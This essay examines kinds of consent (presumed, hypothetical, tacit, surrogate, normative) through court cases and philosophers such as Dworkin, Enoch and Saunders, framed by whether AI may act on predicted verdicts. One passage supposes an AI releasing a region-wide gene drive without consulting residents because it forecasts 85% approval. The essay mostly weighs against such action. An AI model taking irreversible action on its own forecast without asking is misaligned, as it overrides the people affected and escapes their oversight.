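# Presumed and hypothetical consent as precedents for AI acting on predicted verdicts

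## Kinds of consent and the cases in which nobody is asked

Consent is permission that makes acceptable an act that would otherwise wrong the person giving it, such as a surgeon's cut or a neighbour's use of their car. Medicine and law generally require consent before anyone acts, but a few institutions go ahead without asking, on the ground that the people affected would agree, or at least have not objected. Their practice may bear on artificial intelligence (AI), because a system that could predict what a patient or a whole population would decide could also act on that prediction without asking.

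The most familiar case is the hospital emergency. A patient arrives unconscious and bleeding, and she will die without a transfusion. A doctor who transfuses a patient without consent normally commits battery, the civil wrong of touching someone without permission, but here the emergency exception to consent protects the doctor. A textbook statement of the exception, quoted by the Ontario Court of Appeal in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), sets three conditions. The patient must be unable to decide, with nobody available who has legal authority to decide for her. Waiting for consent must put her at risk of serious injury or death. And it must be true that a reasonable person would consent and that this patient probably would too. LSU Law's *The Emergency Exception* points out that the exception does not cover routine care for someone who is permanently incapable, who should have a guardian.

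Lawyers disagree about whether any of this is consent. Courts have often said that the patient consents by implication. Justice Robins, who wrote the Ontario judgment, thought it more accurate to say that necessity gives the doctor a privilege to act, though he added that on either view the law assumes the patient would want help. The American law professor Kenneth Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, classes the exception as an unusually compelling kind of presumed consent. A 2019 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, an influential summary of American law for which Simons was the lead drafter, lists the exception under its own heading. On all of these views, the justification for treatment depends on the danger and the impossibility of asking, as well as on the guess about what the patient would want.

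### The card in the purse

In June 1979, Georgette Malette, aged 57, arrived unconscious at the hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, after a head-on collision that killed her husband. A nurse found a card in her purse, written in French and signed by Malette, but undated and unwitnessed. In it she identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness, refused blood "under any circumstances" and said she fully realised what this implied. David Shulman, the doctor on duty, knew about the card but transfused her when her blood pressure collapsed, and he continued after her daughter arrived and objected. Malette recovered and sued. The trial judge found that Shulman had treated her competently and may well have saved her life, but awarded her $20,000 for battery. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award.

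Shulman was, in effect, making his own prediction about what Malette would want. She might have left her faith since signing the card, signed it under pressure from her family, or never understood the risk. She might also have changed her mind if she had been awake and told that she was about to die. These doubts were not silly, but the judges found nothing in the evidence to support them, and held that a doctor who knows of a refusal can no longer assume that the patient would want help. If there had been real evidence that the card misstated her wishes, Shulman could have treated her like any other emergency patient. So a doctor may act on a guess about what a patient would want when the patient hasn't said, but may not use a guess to overrule what the patient has said.

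The court limited its ruling to these facts and did not rule on refusals by dying patients. Ontario's *Health Care Consent Act, 1996* now sets the same limit, forbidding emergency treatment when the practitioner has reasonable grounds to believe that the patient, while capable and at least 16, expressed a wish to refuse it in such circumstances.

### Six kinds of consent

Judges have used "implied consent" for almost any agreement that nobody voiced, which the American Law Institute draft criticises as confusing. To avoid this, at least six different things need separate names.

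*Actual consent* is permission a person has given, by word or by a recognised sign, as when a patient signs the form for an operation. Simons defines it more loosely, as a willingness that need not be communicated, but a hospital can rely only on a willingness that somebody has shown. Signs can mislead. In an example Simons adapts from an old American case, a ship's passenger tells a friend that she does not want a vaccination, then joins the queue and holds out her arm to the nurse. The nurse is not liable, because she reasonably believed the passenger was agreeing. The nurse misjudged what the passenger wanted at that moment, whereas a forecast concerns a choice the person has not yet made.

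*Tacit consent* is actual consent that a person gives by staying silent, knowing that silence counts as agreement. For example, a chair proposes next Thursday for the next meeting, asks for objections and hears none. If nobody has asked, silence proves little. The philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer, in *Autonomy, consent and the "non-ideal" case*, imagines students raiding his bookshelf while he is putting out a fire elsewhere in the building. He lets them carry on for the moment, but he hasn't consented to the raid.

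*Presumed consent* means treating a person as having agreed unless there is evidence that they did not. In some statutes the term is "deemed consent". A camper presumes consent, for example, when laying a sleeping bag over a companion who has fallen asleep by the fire and begun to shiver.

*Hypothetical consent* is the agreement a person would give under stated conditions, such as being conscious or informed. For example, a walker heading for an unsafe bridge would let a bystander hold him back if he knew of the danger. The example comes from the philosopher David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). The walker is awake and withholding his consent when the bystander grabs him, which makes the case harder than that of the unconscious patient.

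In *deferred consent*, researchers enrol a patient first and ask the patient or family afterwards whether to continue. For example, a paramedic gives a trial drug in the ambulance, and a researcher asks for consent on the ward the next day. Ontario has a similar sequence for ordinary emergency treatment. The doctor may continue only for as long as it reasonably takes to find someone who can decide for the patient, and if the patient regains capacity, her own decision governs. Later consent covers what happens from then on, but it does not mean that the patient chose the first dose.

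*Surrogate consent* comes from another person who has authority to decide, as when a husband agrees to surgery for his unconscious wife. The Ontario act ranks possible surrogates from a legal guardian down to any other relative. If the surrogate knows of a wish that the patient expressed while capable and that fits the circumstances, the surrogate must follow it. Otherwise, the surrogate must act in the patient's best interests. In an emergency, a doctor may override a surrogate who refuses treatment in breach of these principles.

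| Kind | What the person did | What someone else must estimate | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Said yes or gave a recognised sign | Only what the sign meant and how far it reached | The real ones, with the person able to refuse |
| Tacit | Stayed silent, knowing that silence would count | Whether the person heard and understood the question | The real ones, with an easy chance to object |
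| Presumed | Nothing | Whether there is any evidence of an objection | The real ones, with no answer either way |
| Hypothetical | Nothing, or even refused | What the person would choose | Imagined ones: conscious, informed, after discussion |
| Deferred | Nothing at first, then answered | At the start, whether the person will want to continue | The real ones, once the act has begun |
| Surrogate | Nothing at the time, though earlier wishes may exist | The person's wishes or, failing those, their best interests | Real for the surrogate, often imagined for the patient |

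Presumed and hypothetical consent can occur separately, although Simons uses the two names for a single category. A presumption is a rule about what to do with silence, so a legislature can presume agreement without knowing how many people would agree. A forecast of agreement can be accurate even when no law entitles anyone to act on it. Hypothetical consent also depends on its conditions in a way that presumed consent does not. The same person might say no today and yes after a week of discussion, so whoever picks the conditions has some control over the answer.

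The Ontario act leaves it to other law to govern surrogate consent for research and for the removal of tissue for transplant. In these two fields, institutions have gone furthest in acting without asking the person concerned. Under an opt-out system of organ donation, adults count as potential donors after death unless they have objected, even if they never thought about it. In emergency research, doctors test treatments for conditions such as cardiac arrest on patients who are unable to consent. The United States permits some of these trials under a federal rule, the exception from informed consent (21 CFR 50.24), which requires other safeguards in place of the patient's consent.

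### What a forecast is for

People who say they acted on what someone "would have wanted" may mean any of three things, and how much they have to justify depends on which one they mean.

People who act on a forecast of someone's verdict may be treating the forecast as evidence. A nurse who expects a patient to refuse a feeding tube has good reason to raise the subject early. Enoch compares this use with the question "What would Jesus do?", which can guide a believer to the right action even if the action isn't right because Jesus would do it. Such evidence is useful and fairly harmless, since the person's own answer overrides it as soon as they give one.

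A forecast can also break a tie. Suppose a surgeon may lawfully operate on an unconscious patient and has two equally good procedures to choose from, one with a worse scar and the other with a slower recovery. The surgeon should pick the one the patient would have picked. The forecast settles only which operation to perform, because the authority to operate comes from another source. Under Ontario law, predicted preferences have a somewhat larger role. A surrogate deciding what is in a patient's best interests must consider the values the patient held and, the surrogate believes, would still act on, along with the treatment's likely benefits and harms. Enoch also allows that hypothetical consent may carry some moral weight even where it does not make a forbidden act permissible.

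The contested use of a forecast is as permission for an act that would otherwise wrong the person. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Simons quotes, would accept this only when the evidence that the person would agree is overwhelming, there is no time to ask, and the act averts a serious loss, as when a bystander shoves a man out of the path of a truck. Simons also accepts it for some trivial contacts. A woman in a cinema may tap a stranger on the shoulder to ask her to turn off her phone. Custom allows the tap, and the stranger can object at once. The woman would lose this defence if she knew beforehand that the stranger would mind.

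Most of what people care about lies somewhere between the truck and the tap, and in those cases Simons does not let prediction replace asking when asking is feasible. Otherwise a doctor could treat a conscious patient without asking, relying on "reliable estimates of the typical patient's predilections". Simons grants that the estimates are reliable but objects because the decision belongs to the patient. If that is right, more accurate forecasting does little to answer the objection. A defender of forecasts can reply that asking takes time, that the delay is sometimes fatal, and that the duty to ask developed among people who guessed badly. This reply has some force where delay is deadly, but much less where the patient could answer in a minute.

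Consent is harder to presume for a crowd than for a single patient, because some people may welcome what others would refuse. Simons imagines an operator who advertises a haunted-house ride as a quiet river trip. Some customers would enjoy the fright more because they didn't expect it. Simons would still hold the operator liable, because many others would be badly upset and never had the chance to stay away. The lie makes this an easy case, but Simons's reason is the risk to the customers who would object, and that risk would exist without the lie.

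### A forecast about a region

A gene drive is a genetic change that raises its own odds of being inherited, so it can spread through a wild population over generations. Target Malaria, a research consortium, wants to use gene drives to shrink the populations of the four mosquito species that carry most of Africa's malaria. African Union countries had 270 million cases of malaria in 2024. The consortium hopes to begin field trials by 2030. Nobody has yet released gene drive mosquitoes in the wild, according to its *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026).

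So far the developers have asked for consent first. Before a release in Burkina Faso of modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive, the team obtained official approvals, the agreement of the inhabitants of Souroukoudingan and the individual consent of research participants, according to Target Malaria's *Release of genetically modified mosquitoes*. The national authorities nevertheless ordered the project to suspend its activities in August 2025, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*.

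Now suppose an AI system could release a gene drive that would wipe out the malaria mosquitoes in one region. It has not consulted the residents, but it predicts, soundly, that 85% of them would approve after discussion. This is a forecast of hypothetical consent, because the discussion has not taken place. Unlike an unconscious patient, the residents could answer if asked. The 85% is also a share of the population, not a level of confidence about one patient's answer. In a region of 200,000 people, the system is predicting 30,000 refusals, and none of those people can carry a card that would exempt them. But each year of consultation would be another year of malaria, so the question is whether the system may act without asking.

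## Whether hypothetical consent can justify an act

An accurate forecast that 85% of residents would approve does not settle whether anyone has permission to release the mosquitoes. For the forecast to count as permission, agreement that the residents never gave must change what others may do to them. Philosophers have raised two objections. One is that consent is a power that has no effect unless someone uses it. The other is that any justification comes from the person's reasons for agreeing, so the imagined agreement adds nothing.

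### No contract at all

The objection about unused powers became famous as a criticism of the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people who must agree on the basic rules of their society while temporarily unaware of their own talents, tastes and ambitions. He argued that self-interested people in this "original position" would choose the greatest political liberty that everyone can share, and would allow inequalities of wealth and power only where these benefit the worst-off.

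In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin accepted for the sake of argument that people in the original position would choose Rawls's principles of justice. He asked why that choice should matter to people who have never been in that position, since a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". An actual contract is in itself a strong reason to hold someone to its terms, even if he misjudged his own interests and signed a bad bargain.

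Dworkin imagines poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. He might well have agreed to abandon such hands if somebody had raised the matter before the game. Pointing this out is just a vivid way of saying that abandoning the hand is fair, which needs its own argument. He might also have agreed for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as badly wanting a game when the other player insisted on the rule. In that case, admitting that he would have agreed gives him no reason to abandon the hand now. Imagined choices may still help people work out what is fair, and Dworkin used hypothetical reasoning in his own theory of justice, as Clayton notes in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning* (2015).

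Whether a person would consent can also depend on when he is asked. An owner who does not know what his painting is worth would sell it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have said yes on Monday.

Dworkin allowed an exception. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would accept a transfusion, that fact helps to justify giving him one, even if the man later has a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. Unlike the owner of the painting, the man was inclined to agree at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor had to act. Dworkin wrote that he "has lost nothing by not being consulted", because he would have consented.

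People can lose something by not being consulted, though, even when they would have said yes. The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in an unpublished manuscript that Enoch cites, describes an absent colleague who would gladly lend his book to someone who asked, but would resent their borrowing it without asking. A prediction that he would agree is correct for that day and those circumstances, so it seems to meet Dworkin's condition. But the colleague still has a complaint, because he cares about who decides as well as what happens to the book.

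Enoch suggests that in such cases it may be better to ask what the colleague's ideal adviser would want done, given what the colleague is actually like. The adviser would presumably say to leave the book alone until the colleague gets back. So a forecaster would have to predict both what the colleague would say about the book and how he feels about people acting on forecasts.

### The Transitivity Argument

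Hypothetical consent can look as useless as hypothetical water. It doesn't help a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions, Enoch observes, and nobody gets a medal for a race they would have won. He then sets out the objection about reasons as an explicit argument. The unconscious patient would accept a transfusion because she wants to live, fears death and cares about people and projects that she would otherwise lose. These seem to be good enough reasons for the doctor to go ahead, whether or not anyone mentions consent. Applied to her case, the argument runs as follows, where "in virtue of" means that one fact makes another the case:

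1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the patient's hypothetical consent.
2. The patient would consent in virtue of her underlying reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. "In virtue of" is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. Therefore, the transfusion is permissible in virtue of her underlying reasons.
5. Therefore, her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

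Line 1 is what defenders of hypothetical consent want to claim. Someone could reject line 2 by insisting that the patient would consent for no reason. Enoch finds this implausible. People ask what she would say if she were awake, rather than in some other imagined situation, presumably because she could then take the relevant considerations into account.

"In virtue of" could mean different things in lines 1 and 2, so line 3 may be less safe than it looks. Suppose the patient would consent only because she obeys doctors blindly. Her obedience would cause her consent without being a good reason for the transfusion, so line 2 would describe a causal link and line 1 a moral one. Enoch doesn't rely on this ambiguity, because the argument still applies in full whenever someone would consent for good reasons. For example, a citizen might accept the state's authority if he were rational, because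 life without a state would be terrible. If that is a good reason, it seems to justify the state directly.

Together, the two objections produce a dilemma, which Enoch states using the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between will-based and reason-based theories of consent. If hypothetical consent matters because it involves the person's will, the objection is that her will was never involved. If it matters because it reveals her reasons, those reasons can justify the act without it.

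Enoch accepts the Transitivity Argument through line 4 but denies that line 5 follows. A fact can depend on deeper facts and still be the best explanation of something else. For instance, different materials may be soluble in water because of different physical structures. If a biological process needs a soluble substance, and any would do, then the substance's solubility explains the process better than its particular structure does. Philosophers call properties like solubility "multiply realizable" because many different structures can produce, or "realise", them.

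The patient's consent might work the same way. She might have agreed out of fear of death, love of life, duty to her family, blind obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may proceed in all these cases, but not where she would have refused, then the permissible cases have in common that she would have agreed. That is the doctor's reason to proceed, even if her own reason would have been love of life. Actual consent has the same structure, since a patient's signature normally counts whatever her motives.

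How well this reply works depends on the imagined conditions. It works for "had she been conscious" and, in the case of the walker at the unsafe bridge, for "had he been informed", since his exact reason for turning back doesn't matter. It works much less well for "had he been rational". If being rational means responding to good reasons, then asking what a rational person would accept amounts to asking which reasons are good. This problem doesn't arise if rationality means only pursuing one's goals efficiently, whatever they are.

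The gene drive forecast assumes that a discussion takes place. If the discussion merely informs the residents, the forecast is still about them. But if the forecaster counts the discussion as finished only when people have accepted the better argument, any justification for releasing the mosquitoes comes from that argument, and anyone who wants to release them should defend it directly.

Multiple realizability shows only that hypothetical consent could matter. Enoch's evidence that it does matter comes from comparing patients.

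### Which refusals count

Enoch compares two unconscious patients, an ordinary one who would happily accept blood if she were awake and a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds. Neither has consented, and Enoch stipulates that survival would be equally good for both. Even so, transfusing the believer seems more troubling, and the natural explanation is that she would have refused. Enoch is sure that there is a moral difference between the two cases, though he isn't sure that treating her would be wrong. Similarly, someone who thinks boxing is wrong can still think that a punch is less wrong when the other boxer has agreed to fight.

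The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that if doctors should not transfuse such a patient, this is because surviving by means he strongly opposes would be bad for him. That would make the case one about welfare. Enoch replies that the patient may accept that surviving would be good for him, even though his religion forbids the transfusion.

Enoch's next patient is terrified of needles. He too is unconscious and would refuse if awake, but Enoch thinks transfusing him is clearly permissible. Both patients would say no, so a forecast of their answers cannot explain the difference between the cases. What they would say if they were rational cannot explain it either, since Enoch can stipulate that a rational version of either would accept the blood. Nor can how they would feel afterwards, because the believer might be quite happy with the outcome and treating her would still have been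 more troubling. If both would be upset to find out, Enoch thinks hiding the transfusion from the anxious man would be much less wrong than hiding it from the believer.

Enoch's explanation is that the believer's commitment is deeper. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their own desires. The believer wants to refuse blood and wants to keep wanting that. The anxious man may wish he could get rid of his fear, or at least that it didn't determine whether he lives. Both may feel equally strongly about the needle, but treating the believer is an "assault on the self" in a way that treating the anxious man is not.

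This is a problem for anyone who hopes to act on predicted answers. If Enoch is right, a doctor who follows a perfectly accurate prediction of what the anxious man would say does the wrong thing. The doctor has to know which attitudes the man himself endorses, and that is much harder to check than a yes or a no. Enoch concedes in a footnote that building this into institutions raises serious problems, because people may not want the state to diagnose citizens' deep commitments.

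It also revives the worry that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. If deep commitments decide these cases, perhaps nobody needs to ask what the patient would have said. Enoch answers partly by appealing to multiple realizability again. A Jehovah's Witness and a Christian Scientist would have the same claim on a doctor who believes neither doctrine, because each would refuse treatment out of a deep commitment.

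Enoch also uses a case from the legal philosopher Alec Walen to separate commitment from consent. A weak-willed Christian Scientist is as devout as any other but would give in and ask for blood if he were awake and facing death. If he does ask while awake, Enoch thinks the doctor should give it to him. If he is unconscious, his commitment counts against the transfusion, but his predicted consent counts in favour. Enoch suggests that this case differs from both that of a steadfast believer and that of a patient with no such faith, so commitment and consent must each carry some weight. This conclusion relies heavily on a case he admits is unclear to him. He doesn't seem to mind much, because he thinks defenders of hypothetical consent can get most of what they want from deep commitments anyway.

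### The salt at dinner

People want control even over choices that involve no deep commitment, such as whether to salt their food. Enoch imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. He tells her that he understands the risk, that it is his body and his life, and that he wants the salt. If she still won't pass it, she offends against his autonomy.

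Enoch therefore distinguishes two interests that are often called autonomy. *Nonalienation* is a person's interest in being treated in line with their own deep commitments. *Sovereignty* is a person's interest in having the final say on a matter that is theirs to decide. An act can serve one at the expense of the other. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2024), Enoch describes being deeply committed to a diet and about to give in to a fancy dessert when his son takes it away. The son serves his father's interest in nonalienation but overrides his sovereignty. Enoch acknowledges in the same paper that Brudney and Lantos drew this distinction in 2011, writing about medical ethics.

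For Enoch, whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on why actual consent matters. Hypothetical water is no use because people want water to quench their thirst. If a doctor needs a patient's consent to avoid treating her against her deepest commitments, knowing what she would agree to may be enough, so hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation. It can never serve sovereignty, where the doctor needs consent because the decision belongs to the patient, since she hasn't made that decision.

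Sex is the plainest example. Enoch thinks no ending to the sentence "she said no, but she would have consented if..." makes sex permissible. People have such a strong interest in deciding this for themselves that the accuracy of the prediction makes no difference.

By contrast, an unconscious patient can't decide anything at the moment of treatment, so Enoch thinks sovereignty no longer matters in the same way and the main remaining concern is nonalienation. That makes the emergency room a favourable setting for hypothetical consent. It is less favourable when the patient has already used her final say, as Georgette Malette had by signing her card.

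Sovereignty leaves some room for interpretation. A musician who finds what looks like a slip in a composer's score may correct it and claim to be respecting her authority over the piece. If the composer insists that it isn't a mistake, the musician might still appeal to her deeper musical commitments, but can't plausibly claim to be respecting her authority.

Enoch argues that sovereignty is of the utmost importance in politics. If citizens reach an impasse and one side forces its policy on the other, he finds it ludicrous to tell the losers that their liberty is intact because their own deeper commitments support the policy. He also imagines a dictatorship that governs in harmony with everyone's deep commitments but gives the governed no say. The harmony would count in its favour, but it would still be a dictatorship. He concludes that accounts of legitimate political authority based on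 hypothetical consent are "hopeless".

The salt example needs some adjustment before it applies to politics. Enoch can have the final say over his own salt, but no single citizen has it over a tax or a war, and people who lose a vote in a democracy have to live with a decision they opposed. The dictator's subjects lack a share in the decision, which is less than the final say. That lack is probably enough to support Enoch's conclusion, since even a perfectly accurate forecaster, human or machine, would give them no share. But it doesn't settle how large a share people need, or on which questions.

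### Justifying a rule without enforcing it

Hypothetical consent might still have a role in politics if it serves some purpose other than giving permission. Cynthia Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, agrees with Dworkin that hypothetical consent can't bind anyone. If someone weeds her garden without asking and then demands $25 because she would have agreed to pay it, he has no right to the money, though he would if she had actually agreed. On her view, only actual consent licenses coercion.

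But Stark thinks that justifying a principle is different from justifying its enforcement. Few people believe that the rule against harming others applies only to those who have consented to it, so such rules don't need actual consent to be binding. A moral theory based on hypothetical consent is meant to show that people have a reason to follow a rule of their own accord, and they can have that reason even if nobody has actually agreed to the rule.

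Similarly, she counts political principles as legitimate if suitably idealised people would choose them. Legitimacy doesn't by itself oblige anyone to obey. The government of Canada may be legitimate, for example, but an American at home is not normally bound by its laws. Citizens' obligations need a further source, which for Rawls was a natural duty to support just institutions.

Critics reply that ideal people would choose good principles only because the principles were already good, which is the Transitivity Argument in another form. Stark answers that in Rawls's theory, the fact that people reasoning under fair conditions would choose a principle makes that principle just, much as any outcome of a fair procedure is fair. She thinks this is useful in a society whose members disagree about morality, because it can justify principles without assuming that any one moral outlook is correct.

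Enoch says he is unconvinced by this account of politics, but he and Stark hold similar views on acting without permission. Stark thinks hypothetical consent can help show which principles are worth adopting, but that imposing them requires some other authority. She also warns against treating a reason to agree as agreement. Surgery performed on a person against her will is not voluntary, however good her reasons for having it.

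A forecast about actual residents doesn't fit easily into Stark's theory, which concerns principles that everyone has reason to accept. The approval of 85% of a population doesn't show that the other 15% have such a reason.

### When refusing would be wrong

David Estlund, another political philosopher, thinks people can sometimes be under authority because of consent they never gave. By authority he means the moral power to require someone to do something by telling them to do it. Most philosophers accept that consent given under duress can be void, as though the person had never consented. Estlund argues that a refusal may also be void if it would be wrong to refuse, and that the person may then be under authority just as if they had agreed. He calls this *normative consent*.

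On his view, it makes no difference whether anybody asked. If the person's refusal would have been void, the result would have been the same whether they agreed or refused.

Estlund replies to what he calls the "bypass objection", the worry that whatever makes it wrong to refuse consent might create the authority directly, so that consent is no part of the explanation. He first separates what guarantees a fact from what explains it. If someone has won a gold medal in gymnastics, she must be strong, but the medal doesn't explain her strength. So even if the facts that make refusal wrong guarantee that the authority exists, they may not fully explain it. He then grants that they may explain it in part, by making it a duty to consent, but the duty can still help to explain the authority even though it rests on those facts.

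Estlund himself asks why consent is still worth mentioning at all. It would be bizarre, he says, to explain his baldness by saying that he was powerless to prevent it. But if he could usually prevent baldness in others, it would be informative to learn that his power failed in his own case. Similarly, refusals usually have moral force, so pointing out that a particular refusal lacks it can explain something.

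Enoch thinks Estlund's theory is especially vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument. In the imagined condition, the person chooses as morality requires, and the reasons for that requirement seem able to justify the authority on their own. Estlund also concedes that the distinctive part of his theory, a claim about when refusing has no effect, need not reflect what the person actually wants.

He contrasts this with how doctors think about a patient in a coma. Suppose the patient is a saxophonist, and the doctors can either remove the fingers of his left hand, which would end his career, or let a disease spread that would leave him unable to sing. They would want to know how this patient would weigh the two losses. An answer based on the patient's own beliefs and desires has at least some connection to his will, which a claim about what anyone ought to accept may lack.

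A further difficulty is that wrongful refusals are often still binding. Estlund imagines a dog that has settled in a neighbour's yard. The neighbour refuses to let the dog's owner in, purely to frustrate him. The refusal is wrong, but if the dog is in no danger and will soon come out, the owner may still have to stay off the property. Similarly, someone who withdraws consent to sex just to anger a partner may be acting badly, but the partner must still stop.

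Estlund suggests that people have a stronger interest in keeping others from interfering with their bodies and property than in avoiding duties to obey. Wrongly refusing consent might therefore not exempt someone from a duty to pay taxes, but could still make it impermissible to kiss them. He admits that he hasn't explained where the line between such cases falls or why. If it falls roughly there, normative consent is a poor basis for doing things to people's bodies, which is a problem for philosophers who apply it to organ donation.

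### The bacon in the cafeteria

Enoch's position depends heavily on why sovereignty matters. In 2017 he left open the possibility that it matters only because it usually accompanies nonalienation. If so, people would have little reason to insist on deciding for themselves when a forecaster could serve their commitments better than they do. The philosopher Mikhail Valdman had gone further in 2010, arguing that this kind of control has no value.

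*Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022) is Enoch's longer discussion of how the two interests are related. By 2024 he was insisting that an account of autonomy has to include both. In reply to Valdman, he appeals to intuition, challenging anyone who sides with Valdman to watch a clip from *Curb Your Enthusiasm* and maintain that the hostess's autonomy isn't compromised at all. He offers little else there to persuade a reader who doesn't share the intuition about the hostess or the salt.

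The 2024 article also sets a higher standard for full autonomy, which requires people to live by their commitments *because* they exercised their final say. Enoch imagines that he keeps kosher but sometimes struggles to resist bacon. The owner of his cafeteria knows that people tend to choose food at eye level, and so puts the bacon higher or lower. Enoch can still take it just as easily, so he has kept his sovereignty, and he ends up eating in line with his commitments. But he doesn't consider this full autonomy, since he kept kosher that day largely because of where the owner put the bacon. He compares himself to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke.

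An intervention can fall short of this ideal without being wrong, and Enoch leaves open which ones are wrong. But the ideal makes it hard to see a default as a mere convenience for people who would have agreed anyway. One of his examples is a retirement plan that enrols employees unless they tick a box to opt out. The employees may want to save more, but Enoch thinks their autonomy is still incomplete if they save only because somebody changed the default.

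## What opt-out donation presumes, and whether it needs consent at all

Opt-out organ donation sets a default, much as Enoch's retirement plan does, but this default concerns people's bodies and takes effect after they die. Under the alternative, an opt-in system, surgeons may take organs only if the donor agreed while alive or, in many countries, if the family agrees after the death.

Supporters of opt-out often point to a gap between what people tell pollsters and what they do. In *Normative Consent Is Not Consent*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2013) reported that only 25% of people in the United Kingdom had registered as donors under the opt-in law of the time, while an official taskforce estimated that 65% to 90% were willing to donate. Supporters argue that if most silent people would say yes, the law may treat their silence as a yes, which is why these systems are popularly called "presumed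 consent".

### A probable wish is not probable consent

In *Can consent be presumed?* (2011), the Dutch philosopher Govert den Hartogh argues that the term "presumed consent" rests on a mistake about what consent is. Under a presumption, people are to proceed as if something were true without compelling evidence for it, unless they find sufficient evidence against it. For example, a court may presume that a sailor missing for many years is dead and let his heirs have the house, but the presumption no longer holds if he returns.

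If consent is a state of mind, such as being in favour of donation, a hospital could presume it in much the same way. Polls would be evidence of what the dead person probably thought, and a registered objection would count against the presumption. But den Hartogh argues that consent is a public act by which someone authorises others to do what they otherwise may not. A woman who dies on her way to the polling station has not voted, however certain her neighbours are about which candidate she preferred. Similarly, a person who favoured donation but never told anyone has not authorised it. Nobody knows whether the sailor drowned, so a presumption can settle the doubt. But everyone knows that the silent donor signed nothing, so even a 90% chance that she would have liked to sign is no reason to presume that she did.

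The political philosopher Ben Saunders supports opt-out, but in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions* (2012) he agrees that consent is an act. In *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent* (2023), he imagines a country with an opt-in system in which 99% of people have signed up. A surgeon takes organs from a body without checking the register, because she thinks the person is overwhelmingly likely to be on it. She really is presuming an act of consent, and she is almost certainly right. Saunders still calls her irresponsible. She could have checked, and a sign-up rate of 99.9% would not excuse her.

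Den Hartogh's argument has less force against someone who, like Simons, counts an unspoken willingness as consent. But even a willingness has to exist before anyone can presume it. In a 2005 BBC survey that Manson cites, 90% of people favoured donation, yet 45% said they hadn't opted in because they "hadn't really thought about it". Some of them may have been making excuses, but the others had no settled attitude, so a pollster could at most estimate what they would decide if they thought about it. Relying on that estimate means relying on hypothetical consent, with all its difficulties about who chooses the conditions.

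Den Hartogh concluded that the opt-out systems of his day did not meet the requirement that the dead person have consented. A defender of opt-out must therefore show either that silence can be an act of consent or that surgeons may sometimes remove organs without such an act.

### When silence is an answer

The Institute of Medicine's *Organ Donation* (2006), a report by an American expert committee, draws on Simmons and Childress to set out when silence counts as tacit consent. The silent person must know what is happening and that it is time to agree or refuse. She must have a reasonable period in which to object and know that objections will not count after it ends. She must also know how to object, and objecting must be fairly easy and have no serious bad consequences for her. When all these conditions are met, nobody needs to guess what she wanted.

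Den Hartogh accepts this in principle. In *Tacitly consenting to donate one's organs* (2011), he argues that law or convention can make silence count as genuine consent if people are fully informed about what it means and can object without significant burden. The condition about time is a little awkward to apply to organ donation. The period for objecting ends when a person dies or loses capacity, and few people know when that will be, so someone who means to opt out may leave it too late.

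The bigger problem is that many people don't know the rules. Douglas MacKay's *Opt-out and consent* (2015) cites a Eurobarometer survey in which only 28% of Europeans knew their country's rules on donation and transplantation. In countries with opt-out systems, the figure was 19% in Austria, 21% in Spain and 33% in France. The survey asked about the rules in general, so some people who didn't know them may still have known that silence counts as agreement. But the figures are so low that it would be rash to read most people's silence as a decision.

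MacKay describes Peter, a 45-year-old Austrian who sees a few government advertisements about donation but doesn't take them in, so he never learns that he counts as a donor. After an accident leaves him brain-dead, with no family to consult, surgeons lawfully take his organs. Saunders had argued that such a person's consent can still be valid, because ignorance of the law is no excuse. MacKay replies that this maxim can protect the surgeons from a lawsuit, but it doesn't make Peter's inattention a decision to donate.

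Another critic, Jurgen De Wispelaere, objects in *Tacitly opting out of organ donation* (2011) that on Saunders's view, someone who performs the recognised act has consented even if they didn't intend to. De Wispelaere thinks that what people count as agreeing to under a consent procedure should at least match what they want often enough, perhaps more than half the time. Surveys can test whether people's silence matches what they want, but they can't replace the procedure.

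In 2023, Saunders proposed solving the problem of knowledge by sending every adult an explanation of donation and a form to return if they didn't want to donate. He developed this proposal in reply to people who prefer mandated choice, which legally requires everyone to answer yes or no. A government that penalises people for not answering has to assume that they know they must answer. Saunders argues that if it can inform them well enough for that, it can also inform them well enough for their silence to count as consent.

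A returned form shows that its sender noticed the question, which silence doesn't. Saunders accepts this but points out that people also tick boxes without reading them, as they do with website cookies. His scheme seems good enough for someone who reads the letter and leaves it in a drawer. It doesn't work for someone who never opened the letter, and after death a hospital can't tell which happened. The American Medical Association considers donation under presumed consent ethically appropriate only if it is possible to determine that the individuals knew of the presumption and had an effective and easy way to refuse.

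### A duty to say yes

In an earlier article, *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation* (2010), Saunders tried to show that people's knowledge and wishes are irrelevant. He borrowed Estlund's idea that a refusal may have no force when refusing would be wrong. Saunders argued that most people have a duty to donate, because organs are of no use to the dead and can save the living. If withholding consent is wrong, then the lack of consent need not stop the surgeons, and nobody has to work out what the dead person would have said.

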